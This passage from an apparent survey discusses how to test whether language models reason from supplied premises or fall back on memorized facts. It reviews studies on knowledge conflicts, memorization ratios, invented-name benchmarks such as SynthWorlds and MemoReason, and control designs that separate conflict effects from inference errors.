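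Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will follow a changed rule. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. When the rules contradicted what the models had learned, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. The paper interprets their written reasoning as reciting the rule they remembered. If so, most of the additional wrong answers came from memory.

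### Right steps and a wrong answer

A wrong final answer can also follow correct reasoning. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) built the Novel Operator Test. Each problem defines a logical operator with a table and asks for the value of a chain such as (A BLIF B) BLIF C. BLIF gives "true" only if its first input is true and its second is false. Some operators are familiar, such as IF-THEN. ZENT is the familiar XOR ("one or the other, but not both") under a new name. A problem's depth is the number of operations in its chain.

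At depth 5, none of the five models did significantly worse with the new name, ZENT, than with XOR. GPT-4o at first seemed to, scoring 44% on ZENT and 98% on XOR, but this was because the researchers had limited responses to 256 tokens. GPT-4o wrote much more when the operator was unfamiliar, and the limit cut off its responses. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it scored 100% on ZENT. Any altered task that leads a model to write more could produce a false drop in the same way.

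At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last one gave "true", but the stated answer was "False". Eight of these errors were on IF-THEN and ten on ZENT, so unfamiliar logic can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers showed the 31 chains to Claude in new conversations and asked what the last step had given, it answered correctly every time. On a separate set of 300 problems, a prompt that made it look up each step in the table reduced its errors from 34 to none.

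Rao and colleagues attribute the errors to how models generate text one piece at a time. The prompt may also have contributed. It included an instruction to answer with only "True" or "False", but Claude wrote about 350 tokens of working anyway. The prompt that removed the errors doesn't contain this instruction, so the lookups may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers also tested GPT-4o with a request for step-by-step reasoning in place of the instruction, but they didn't test Claude this way at depth 7.

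Claude's accuracy also recovered at depth 8, with no errors on the unfamiliar operators, which would be surprising if longer chains caused the errors. When the researchers reran the 31 failed problems at temperature zero, only 46% failed in the same way again. The overall rate of such errors stayed near 6% at every temperature, so Claude seems to have been generally prone to the error, but which problems it failed on was partly due to chance. The reasoning model o3-mini made no errors at depth 7.

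These cases only narrowly fit the definition of an inference error, because the model had already written the right conclusion. A tester who scores the last step as well as the stated answer can separate them from cases where the reasoning went wrong.

True-or-false answers make other errors harder to interpret. On DREM, which gives "true" when its inputs match, all 14 of Claude's errors at depth 2 were the answers AND would have given. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude substituted the familiar operator. But a chain of two ANDs is false for seven of the eight possible inputs, so a model that answered "False" when unsure would have made mostly the same errors.

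## When memory competes with the prompt

A model that answers "Africa" under the Peru premise may have reasoned correctly from the fact it remembers. If it often does this, it tends to use its memory instead of the prompt, but it could still be very good at combining facts.

A model may also give the remembered answer because it can't work one out from the Peru premise. A tester who blamed every remembered answer on the knowledge conflict would miss this weakness in inference.

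### The memorization ratio

The usual measure of this preference comes from work on older question answering systems. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions paired with passages containing the answers, and replaced each answer throughout its passage with another name. In one passage, which described the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in World War I.

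If $p_o$ is the share of memory answers and $p_s$ is the share of answers that match the altered passage, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A model that gives 15 memory answers, 45 prompt answers and 40 other answers to 100 questions has a ratio of 15/60, or 25%. A model with 5 memory answers, 15 prompt answers and 80 other answers has the same ratio, although it gives twice as many other answers. The ratio leaves out these other answers, where a tester would look for inference errors.

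Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a Google model, after training it to answer questions from a passage. It answered from memory up to 20% of the time when trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and up to 75% when trained on questions about news articles. Larger models relied on memory more. On questions similar to the training data, the share of answers from memory rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

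These results are mostly about answers the models had learned from the question sets. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared in training. The low figure might mean that the model trusted the passage, or that it had no memorized answer to compete with it. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions the model got right with the original passage, but it could have read those answers from the text. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes this problem for low ratios in general. A tester can avoid it by keeping only questions the model reliably answers without a passage.

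The answers that the ratio leaves out are also hard to interpret. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of them, and in 19 the model had given an answer that wasn't in the passage. For example, when a passage was altered to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". The model had answered these questions correctly before the swap. A strange premise can therefore cause errors that look like bad inference but don't occur with an ordinary premise. In another 8 of the 40, the model had given the original or the substituted answer in different words.

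Some errors came from changing the text, even when the change didn't conflict with the model's memory. When the researchers replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", the model gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. About 40% of a sample of these answers were the original answer in different words, but most of the rest were errors. Rewording the true facts before altering them is therefore a useful control.

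### True corrections to false memories

Altered passages are rare in ordinary use, and a conflict more often arises because the model is wrong and the document is right. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested this case on six question sets. They asked each question without the document, kept those the model got wrong in a way that contradicted the document, and asked them again with the document in the prompt. One model, for instance, answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, when the document said he caught cholera.

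| Answer with the document | Llama 2 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| Same wrong answer as before | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| A different wrong answer | 21.3% | 20.6% |

These figures are averages over the six sets. Across the sets and the three main models, the share that kept the remembered answer ranged from 0.1% to 6.2%. The memorization ratio works out to about 2% for Llama 2 and 3% for Mixtral, and nearly all the remaining errors were new wrong answers.

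Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models rarely ignore a real document. That seems right for documents that correct a model's mistake, but it may not hold for altered premises. The models were newer than T5, and at least one prompt told them to extract the answer directly from the text. The researchers had also selected questions the models got wrong, so many of the models' original answers were probably guesses, which a document can override more easily than a well-learned fact like Nairobi being in Kenya. A tester who alters premises usually starts from well-learned facts.

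When a model did keep its wrong answer, the document often contained that answer. For example, one question asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay, with Beyoncé as a guest, and the model kept its earlier answer, "Beyoncé". When Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer, that answer appeared in the document 32% to 88% of the time, depending on the question set, compared with 5% to 28% across all cases.

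To test whether mentioning the model's wrong answer in the document caused the error, Kortukov and colleagues added that answer to the end of the document, after the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, the share of questions on which Llama 2 7B kept its answer rose from 1.4% to 12.5%, and its accuracy fell by 9.5 points. They call this effect "parametric bias". Adding a wrong answer that the model hadn't given would help show whether the effect depends on memory, since the model might pick any plausible name added to the document.

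This matters for the Peru premise. Adding "Kenya is in Africa" to prevent copying also puts the answer from the model's memory in the prompt, which could make the model more likely to give that answer. A tester could add a fact about a third continent instead.

The researchers also tried removing the wrong answer from the document. Models then gave that answer less often, but their accuracy hardly changed and usually fell slightly. In most of these cases, they seem to have given a different wrong answer instead. The models probably had trouble reading those documents anyway, and picked the remembered answer because it was available. Giving a remembered answer therefore doesn't prove that memory caused the error.

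### What makes memory more likely to win

Whether a model follows the passage or its memory depends partly on how well it knows the original fact, as the difference between familiar and new questions in the T5 results suggests. The plausibility of the replacement also matters. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name, so that a passage might give "the United Nations" as a year, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. Ignoring the passage is sensible in that case. On familiar questions, T5 was also more likely to accept a famous person as the new answer than an obscure one.

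A model's training also affects how much it relies on supplied text. T5 relied on memory more when its training passages often lacked the answer, and very little when they always contained it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a system trained with several passages per question. The system's memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. Longpre and colleagues lowered the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions by adding altered passages to the training data.

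Current models have had much more varied training, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. But they show that a high ratio can be a learned habit. Training on altered passages made T5 rely more on the passages it was given, and there's no reason to think it also improved T5's reasoning.

Instructions in the prompt can also strongly affect whether a model uses a supplied fact over its memory. In one example from a 2026 experiment with Qwen3-32B, the prompt stated that Martin Luther King Jr. is a citizen of Vietnam and that this fact takes precedence over anything the model knew before. Asked for the capital of his country, the model noted that the statement conflicted with its knowledge, but followed the instruction and answered "Hanoi".

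### Overriding one fact while using another

In most of these experiments, the correct answer is the altered fact itself, so a model can succeed by copying from the prompt without using its memory. Copying isn't enough when a question also requires a remembered fact. In the example from Yamin and colleagues about Paris being in Italy, a model that discarded everything it had learned about France would lose the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

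To test this, the researchers gave models a statement about one cause and effect, then asked a yes-or-no question that required a further link from memory. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 in thinking mode, and a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on 160 similar examples with written reasoning.

| What the statement does | Example | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
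| Repeats a known fact | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
| Adds a new fact | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60% to 75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts a known fact | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 | Higher than GPT-4o |

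The models could answer questions about repeated facts from memory, so their high scores there don't show that they used the statement. Comparing new facts with contradicting ones is more useful because both require the model to use the statement. Accuracy was perhaps 10 to 25 points lower for contradicting facts, and the conflict with memory may well explain those extra errors.

Conflict with memory can't easily explain why models got 25% to 40% of the questions wrong when the statement only added a fact. Yamin and colleagues suggest a weak conflict exists even here, because models expect rain to have no effect on whether a child eats vegetables. The wording may also be responsible. The prompt asked whether one event would "logically" cause the other, and a careful reader could say that eating vegetables doesn't logically guarantee better health. A language model also generated the chains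 of events, so some links that the tested models had to supply may have been doubtful.

The score near 50% is also hard to interpret. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would produce the same score, but the models may not have guessed. If memory and the statement always led to opposite answers, a model that relied only on memory would score zero, and a model that scored 50% would have followed the statement about half the time. Yamin and colleagues do describe the answers as alternating between stored and supplied facts. But in the cactus example, memory and the statement don't clearly lead to opposite answers, since rain can help real cacti grow too.

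A wrong "no" about the cacti could mean that the model answered from memory, made an inference error or rejected the premise. A question with more than two possible answers would have helped distinguish these causes.

### What fine-tuning teaches a small model

Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on invented facts, which let them control exactly what the models knew. Each fact linked two entities by a relation, and together the facts formed a random network. They trained the models on every link and some of the two-step conclusions until the models could work out two-step conclusions they hadn't seen.

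The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions that each came with one altered link. A third of the alterations changed the first step of the question (for the Nairobi question, "Nairobi is the capital of Peru"), a third changed the second step ("Kenya is in Asia") and a third were irrelevant ("Lima is the capital of Chad").

The models quickly learned to repeat the last entity in the altered link. This shortcut works when the alteration affects the second step, because the correct answer, "Asia", is then in the prompt, but it fails for the other two types. The models never did well on questions with an irrelevant alteration, even though these made up a third of their training. They could combine a supplied fact with a stored one, but didn't learn to tell when the supplied fact was relevant.

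The fine-tuning hadn't simply damaged the models' memory, since the same kind of model reached 100% accuracy when fine-tuned to write out the steps of ordinary two-step questions. Mixing altered links into the original training brought accuracy close to 100% on every type of question, and adding a special marker to the altered examples sped this up. So a small model can learn to override one fact and keep the rest, but the timing of the training seems to matter.

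The small models relied too much on the prompt, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 seemed to rely too much on memory. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to the later training of commercial models, which rewards agreement with known facts. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in model size, language and question type.

The small models show why testers need to be careful about scoring. If every altered premise contains the final answer, a model that blindly copies from the prompt gets full marks. Adding questions with an irrelevant alteration, where the right answer is still the real-world one, would expose the copying.

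### Reverting during written reasoning

Written reasoning usually helps models combine facts, but it also gives them more chances to detect that a fact is false. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, trained Qwen3-32B on new facts and asked it multi-hop questions that depended on them. Some facts were realistic, such as an invented person becoming chief executive of McDonald's, and others were implausible, such as Swedish being the official language of Japan. The table shows the percentage of multi-hop questions it answered correctly.

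| Facts | How the model received them | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Training on answers only | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| Implausible | Training on answers only | 89.0 | 43.6 |
| Implausible | Training on reasoning and answers | Not applicable | 83.0 |
| Implausible | In the prompt, with no training | Not applicable | 93.5 |

When the facts were implausible and the model was trained only on answers, its accuracy fell by half if it wrote out its reasoning. In one case, the model had learned that Harry Kendall Thaw, an American, was married to the film director Vishal Bhardwaj, and that Bhardwaj was a citizen of Jamaica. Asked for the citizenship of Thaw's partner, it recalled both facts and concluded "Jamaica". It then wrote, "Wait, but it should be fictional, right?", recalled Thaw's real wife, Evelyn Nesbit, and answered "United States".

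The model drew the right conclusion from the new facts and then discarded it, so this isn't an inference error. If the tester had scored only the final answer, it would have looked like a failure to combine two facts. The written reasoning is unusually helpful here because it includes both the correct conclusion and the point where the model discarded it.

Gao and colleagues don't report how many of the failures were reversions of this kind, but the scores on single facts suggest that reversion could explain most of the drop. When asked directly about an implausible fact, the model was right 98.6% of the time if it answered immediately and 72.3% if it reasoned first. Each multi-hop question depended on one to four new facts. If the model accepted each fact independently 72.3% of the time, it would accept both facts in 52% of two-fact questions and all three in 38% of three-fact questions.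 The measured multi-hop score, 43.6%, is between these, so the drop could have occurred even if the model combined facts as well as before.

Llama 3.1 70B, which writes much shorter reasoning, fell only from 84.8% to 78.3% on the same questions. Gao and colleagues suggest that shorter reasoning gives a model fewer chances to recall the competing fact. The results fit this explanation, though the two models differ in many other ways.

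The facts in this experiment were in the model's weights, not its prompt, so the conflict was between older and newer training. When the researchers put the same implausible facts in the original model's prompt, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, apparently with written reasoning. The task was easier because the prompt contained exactly the facts needed for each question. Still, the result suggests that a model that treats a trained-in fact as doubtful may use the same fact when it appears in the prompt.

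How the researchers stated the facts also mattered. To create the training examples, they had the original model answer questions with the new facts in its prompt. When the facts came as bare statements instead of news stories, the model often wrote in its reasoning that this was "probably a fictional scenario" or expressed similar doubts. It usually followed the facts anyway, but a model trained on this reasoning seemed to learn that the facts applied only when they were in the prompt. Without the facts in its prompt, the trained model answered just 4.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

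There is less evidence about reasoning models that override a premise in the prompt. Even in its thinking mode, GPT-5 scored near 50% on the contradicting statements in Yamin and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues list premise drift among the persistent failures of the six frontier models they tested in 2026, but their long, open-ended questions leave far more room to drift than a two-step question. The two small models in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* also tended to recite remembered rules instead of the ones they were given. These results and the 93.5% for Qwen3-32B suggest that the type of question and the instructions matter at least as much as whether a model reasons before answering.

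### Evidence from inside models

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for the parts of a model that favour memory or the prompt. They used false statements about capital cities, much like the Peru premise, and studied the model's attention heads, which move information between words. They found individual heads that pushed the model towards either the remembered capital or the one in the prompt. Strengthening or weakening the output of one of these heads changed how often the model gave each answer.

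In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu and colleagues (2024) also found that a few specialised attention heads had a large influence on whether a model gave the answer from memory or the one in the prompt. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder and colleagues found that a single direction in a newer model's internal state controlled this choice. They identified the direction in a model trained to follow either source on request, but changing it also controlled the choice in related models without that training.

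These experiments suggest that the choice between memory and the prompt is at least partly separate from reasoning, since researchers can change it without teaching the model anything. However, most of the questions needed only one fact, so the results show which fact the model uses but not whether it can draw a conclusion from it. A control that makes the model favour the prompt in general might make multi-hop answers worse, because the model still needs its memory for any step the prompt doesn't cover.

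It's also unclear how well the details apply to current models that reason at length. A model like Qwen3-32B can accept a fact early in its reasoning and reject it several sentences later, and measuring only at the final answer would miss the change.

### Controls that separate conflict from inference

The most useful control is to keep the inference the same and vary only whether the premise conflicts with memory. For the Peru example, the question could be "On which continent is the country where this city is located?", with one of three premises:

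| Premise | Conflict with memory | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lima is a city in Peru. | None | South America |
| Brelund is a city in Peru. | None, because Brelund is invented | South America |
| Nairobi is a city in Peru. | Strong | South America |

All three versions require the same second fact, that Peru is in South America, and have the same answer. A model that fails only the Nairobi version can evidently do the inference. The Lima version is the weakest test because the model can answer it from memory without using the premise. The Brelund version is therefore the better baseline.

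The baseline can reveal differences that the altered premises hide. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions in the new and contradicting versions:

| | New premise: right | Contradicting premise: right | Memory answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Model B | 62 | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Both models have a memorization ratio of 33% and the same accuracy on contradicting premises, so a test that used only those premises would not distinguish them. But model A's accuracy drops 30 points when the premise conflicts with its memory, so conflict probably caused most of its memory answers. Model B fails almost as often without a conflict, so it seems to have trouble with the task itself. It probably gives many of its memory answers because it can't work out the right one.

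Even for model A, the 10 other wrong answers don't give the rate of inference errors, because we can't tell what the model would have concluded from the premise on the 30 questions where it gave the memory answer. On the other 70, it got 10 wrong, or 14%, compared with 10% for the new premises. A gap that small could be chance, or the conflict may have made the reasoning slightly worse.

The tester should also ask about the premise directly, in a separate conversation with the same prompt: "According to the statement above, which country is Nairobi in?" Without "according to the statement above", the reply "Kenya" could be a reasonable correction. If the model replies "Kenya" even with those words, it probably didn't use the premise, and its answer of "Africa" isn't evidence about its inference.

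As with any supplied fact, a correct reply to a direct question shows only that the model can find the premise, not that it used it. In *BLINDTOCHANGE*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) found a similar gap in models that search the web. When asked directly whether a public figure had died, nearly all the models were right at least 96.5% of the time at their higher reasoning setting. When asked to recommend people for a task that only a living person could do, their accuracy was a median of 27.5 points lower because they suggested people who had died. Most of these models had failed to search for the change, which can't happen when the premise is already in the prompt, but the comparison still shows why a direct question can't replace the main one.

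To find out whether the model reasoned from the remembered fact, a tester could alter a second fact. Suppose the prompt states that Nairobi is a city in Peru and that Kenya is in Oceania. The right answer is still South America. A model that recalls Nairobi's continent directly would answer "Africa". One that answers "Oceania" has almost certainly remembered that Nairobi is in Kenya and then reasoned correctly from the altered fact about Kenya, so its only mistake was using the remembered country instead of the one in the prompt.

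## Replacing real names with invented ones

Fictitious counterparts, like the question about Brelund, prevent a model from using what it remembers about the real names, rather than contradicting it. A tester can make one from a single question or a whole document. If a model does worse on the counterpart, the real names probably helped it in some way, though not necessarily with inference.

### Questions that don't match

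The comparison works only if the questions in both versions are equivalent. For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model replace names and other key words in 300 Wikipedia passages. They translated the results into Chinese and back to change the wording. GPT-4 then wrote three new questions for each passage, with two, three and four steps. For comparison, the researchers drew 900 ordinary questions, 300 each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

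In one comparison, Wu and colleagues report an F1 score of 82.3 on factual questions and 62.8 on altered ones. Tighidet and colleagues, who made the MemoReason benchmark, object that the two sets contain different questions about different texts, so a difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap. For example, a third of the altered questions have four steps, while HotpotQA's typically have two. The answer keys may also differ in quality. GPT-4 marked about 7% of a sample of 300 altered questions as having answers that didn't follow from the text.

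The altered passages aren't entirely fictitious. In one example, an invented coach works for the real Chinese national basketball team, so the passage could introduce a knowledge conflict as well as unfamiliar names. Because an altered question has no real-world original, a tester also can't check whether a wrong answer is the memory answer.

CofCA's other main result doesn't depend on the comparison. GPT-4 answered a question and all of its sub-questions correctly only 36.3% of the time.

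### Two worlds with the same facts

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) avoided the mismatch by building two parallel collections of 6,920 documents each (the paper also gives the number as 6,290). They took about 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and renamed the people, places and organisations. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent. Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They shifted all dates by 39 years, which preserves the intervals between events. They left out other numbers because a mountain 8,848 metres tall can be recognised as Everest under any name.

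A language model first wrote each document with the invented names, so that it couldn't add facts it remembered about the real ones, and then substituted the real names. The researchers also told a model that the invented pages described real things and asked it to guess what they were. They removed every page whose subject it identified.

They call the difference between the two versions the knowledge advantage gap:

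$$KA = P_R - P_S$$

Here $P_R$ is a model's score with real names and $P_S$ is its score on the same task with synthetic (invented) ones. A positive gap means the model did better with real names.

One of the two tasks has 1,200 multi-hop questions, each combining facts from two to four pages. The table shows F1 scores with real names, then with invented ones. For the last column, the prompt contained the gold documents and enough distractors to make ten documents in total.

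| Model | Closed-book | One search | Search between reasoning steps | Gold documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 / 0.2 | 49.8 / 24.4 | 54.3 / 38.1 | 88.1 / 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 / 0.6 | 37.3 / 17.2 | 46.8 / 38.3 | 75.4 / 80.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 / 1.6 | 41.0 / 20.2 | 30.7 / 18.4 | 66.4 / 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 / 1.8 | 43.5 / 22.1 | 38.3 / 23.6 | 73.6 / 82.8 |

In the closed-book setting, the models score 15.5 to 21.4 points lower with invented names than with real ones. This drop is nearly all of each model's real-name score, since no model can know where the invented Caleb Ardent was born. With the gold documents, the models score 2.0 to 10.3 points higher with the invented names.

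According to the paper's abstract, supplying knowledge reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. This is true of search, which leaves a gap of 8.5 to 25.4 points. But a single search found about 56% of the needed documents when the names were real and 45% when they were invented, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from missing facts.

Gu and colleagues think the models did better with invented names because remembered facts didn't distract them from the documents. The scoring may also have lowered their results with real names. Real people and places often have several names, and a model that uses a different one from the answer key scores lower on word overlap. A model may also lose points for a true answer that the documents don't mention, such as another of a person's employers. GPT-5-mini's 2-point difference is small enough to be due to chance.

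In the other task, page navigation, the model has to get from one page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. When six models saw only the links, their success rates were 15.4 to 31.0 points higher with real names than with invented ones. When they could also read the pages, the gap was 9.1 to 21.7 points, or 59% to 70% of each model's original gap.

This doesn't show that the models reasoned worse about invented names. The pages a model has read don't contain everything it needs to know, and it can fill the gaps from memory only when the names are real. In one case, a model looking for the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that because Ghent is in Belgium, its page probably had links to pages about Brussels, though no page the model had visited mentioned Belgium. Even when it could read the pages, GPT-5-mini mentioned something it hadn't yet seen in 35% of its steps with real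 names.

### MemoReason's matched pairs

MemoReason is closer to the gold-fact condition, because the model always has the document it needs. Tighidet and colleagues turned its 100 documents, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, into templates. The 12 questions on each are of four types:

- extractive, where the document states the answer
- arithmetic
- temporal, about dates, ages and durations
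- inference, meaning reasoning that isn't mainly about numbers or dates

For each type, one question has an answer that changes with the names and numbers, one has an answer that stays the same, and one has no answer in the document.

Rules keep each invented document consistent. If a real text reports 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the invented numbers must also add up. Each invented number comes from a range around the real one, which prevents impossible values such as an age of 800. The invented names are pronounceable, and the researchers checked Wikipedia and the web to make sure they didn't already exist.

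Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and questions, and 15 people reviewed them, correcting almost half of the question-answer pairs. The whole process took about 200 hours and produced 12,000 fictitious questions, ten for each original.

All nine models tested did worse on the counterparts with invented names. On arithmetic, temporal and inference questions whose answers change, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and resampling whole documents showed that the fall was significant for every model. The largest drop given in the abstract, 15.7%, is for one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on the inference questions alone. Over all 12 questions, the drops were 1.3 to 5.3 points.

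Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model, answering 95.7% of the original questions and 92.3% of the counterparts correctly. This small drop in accuracy is a 78% increase in its error rate. Claude got the counterpart wrong for 5.5% of the original questions it answered correctly. Some answers also changed from wrong to right, as it got the original wrong for 2.1% of the counterparts it answered correctly.

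More reasoning raised accuracy but didn't close the gap between the original questions and their counterparts. OLMo's thinking version beat the ordinary version by 15.0 points on the original reasoning questions and by 12.6 on the counterparts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high effort, though the increase could be due to chance.

### Reading, remembering or reasoning

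All nine models also did worse on extractive questions whose answers changed, six of them significantly. If invented names mainly harmed inference, these questions should hardly have been affected. The table gives the published changes in percentage points, averaged over the nine models.

| Question type | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | −5.5 | −1.5 |
| Arithmetic | −4.9 | −0.6 |
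| Temporal | −6.0 | −3.6 |
| Inference | −10.8 | −2.0 |

In the first column, scores on the three kinds of reasoning question fell by 7.2 points on average, only 1.7 more than on the extractive ones. Reading errors could explain this difference, because a reasoning question often needs more than one fact. If renaming makes a model miss each fact an extra 5% of the time, its score on questions that need two facts will fall by about 10 points, even if its inference is unchanged.

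However, the answer to an extractive question may itself be an invented name, which the model has to copy correctly, while the answer to an arithmetic question is a number. The drop in performance on extractive questions may therefore overstate how much the difficulty of reading invented names affects arithmetic.

The difference between the columns is larger than most of the differences between question types. The fictitious documents are the same in both columns, so if unfamiliar text were the main problem, we'd expect a larger drop in the second column.

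Scores may drop because the model had been correcting some of its mistakes on the original questions from memory. Suppose a model misreads 10% of documents, real or invented, but knows the real answer in half of those cases. It will score 95% on the originals and 90% on the counterparts, although it reads and reasons equally well on both. Memory probably helps less when the answer doesn't depend on any name or number in the document, which would explain the smaller drops in the second column. A tester could check this by asking the original questions without the documents and setting aside those the model can already answer.

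Errors in the answer key could also widen the difference. When an answer changes, the correct one must be recalculated for every counterpart, so a faulty template can make the key wrong for the counterparts but right for the original. This effect is probably small, since Tighidet and colleagues found and corrected 15 problematic questions, about 1.4% of the set at the time.

The inference questions are the best evidence of a problem beyond reading, since their average drop is almost twice that of the extractive questions. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and temporal questions follow patterns that models have been trained on, whereas inference questions are more varied. But inference questions may also depend more on what a model has learned about the real names.

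### What the original names and numbers supply

A real name can let a model use facts that aren't in the document. Suppose a text describes three astronauts from France, Japan and Canada, and the question is which one is European. Once the countries have invented names, the model can't use the fact that France is in Europe, which it needs to answer. MemoReason's annotators checked that the documents supported the answers, but reviewers can easily overlook a missing fact when everyone knows it.

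Changing the names doesn't always hide the subject. One of MemoReason's fictitious documents describes a country called Velanthor, which was liberated in 1938. A short-lived commonwealth followed but dissolved during the "Telvoran Conflict", and Tarvien Molquesp formed the current semi-presidential system in 1949. Velanthor is recognisably France, the conflict is the Algerian War, and Molquesp is Charles de Gaulle. The annotators broadened some descriptions that would identify a subject, such as "the greatest sprinter", but a sequence of events can identify it too.

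Invented names can also be harder for a model to process. A common name may be a single token, while an unfamiliar one is usually split into several. In an experiment with ChatGPT, *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) replaced relation names such as "trusts" with four to eight random letters. The tokenizer often split these into single letters, and the model reasoned less accurately than with simple labels such as "r1". Unusual single-token symbols didn't solve the problem, because ChatGPT often treated them as typos.

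That model is now old, and MemoReason's pronounceable names should cause less trouble than random letters. But "Molquesp" is probably still harder to read and copy than "de Gaulle".

The same concern applies to *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which disguises puzzles from linguistics olympiads. In these puzzles, the solver works out a language's grammar from a few translated examples. *Think Fast* (2026) explains that most of the languages are extinct or have little text available, but a model could translate the well-known ones, such as Italian, from memory.

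To prevent this, experts designed letter-replacement rules that keep the grammar intact. For example, "gatto" and "gatti", the Italian for "cat" and "cats", might become "bakku" and "bakke". The solver can still see that the last vowel marks the plural, but knowing Italian no longer helps. According to *LingOly-TOO*, Papernotes' summary of the work, the top score among 15 models fell from 0.59 to 0.48. Some of that fall could come from the unusual spelling, which changes how a model splits the words into tokens.

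Changed numbers can matter as much as changed names. Tighidet and colleagues replaced either only the names or only the numbers and dates in documents for 400 questions whose answers stayed the same. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when the names changed and showed no clear drop when the numbers did. Qwen3.5-35B showed the reverse, losing 4.5 points when only the numbers changed. OLMo's thinking version showed no clear drop in either case.

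Qwen's drop may be due to a knowledge conflict, because that version gave real people and events the wrong dates. The new numbers might also be less natural. Keeping them in a realistic range prevents absurd values, but replacing 10 with 13 can still make a sum slightly harder.

The researchers also tested whether the thinking version of OLMo lost more accuracy on documents whose real names were common in its training data. They found no clear relationship, though all the documents were about well-known subjects, so the range of familiarity may have been too narrow to show one.

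SynthWorlds and MemoReason both tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with opposite results. In SynthWorlds, when given the gold documents, the models scored 10.3 and 9.2 points higher with invented names than with real ones. On MemoReason's reasoning questions with changed answers, they scored 7.0 and 8.0 points lower with invented names.

The names may explain part of the difference. SynthWorlds names such as "Caleb Ardent" and "Metrovale" are made of familiar parts, while the instructions for generating MemoReason's names ruled out ordinary first names and surnames. MemoReason's prompt also included an instruction to use only the document. The SynthWorlds prompt didn't, so memory had more chance to interfere in the version with real names. Testing both kinds of invented name on the same documents with the same prompt would isolate the effect of the names.

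### Why memory answers are rare

When a model wrongly answers a MemoReason question that uses invented names, it seldom gives the right answer to the original question. The published rate for reasoning questions is 1.0% to 3.2%, depending on the model. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the models rarely fail by repeating a stored answer.

However, these figures appear to understate the share of failures. According to an appendix, the rate for a related test is an average over questions, with any question the model never failed counted as zero. The main figures are consistent with the same method.

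Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, has a rate of 2.0% over 300 questions with ten counterparts each, and it got 325 of the 3,000 counterparts wrong. Between about 6 and 60 of those failures (2% to 19%) were memory answers, depending on how the failures were spread over the questions. The upper limit is lower for the other eight models, so memory answers are a minority of the failures for all nine models.

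Real-world answers can be much more common under direct conflict, as they were for T5 with altered passages. This is probably because a question about Nairobi contains a name that the model associates with Africa, while a question about Brelund gives it no such cue. To give the real-world answer, the model would first have to recognise the disguised subject.

The low rate is therefore weak evidence about how models answer the original questions. A model could answer all of them from memory and still never give a real-world answer on the counterparts.

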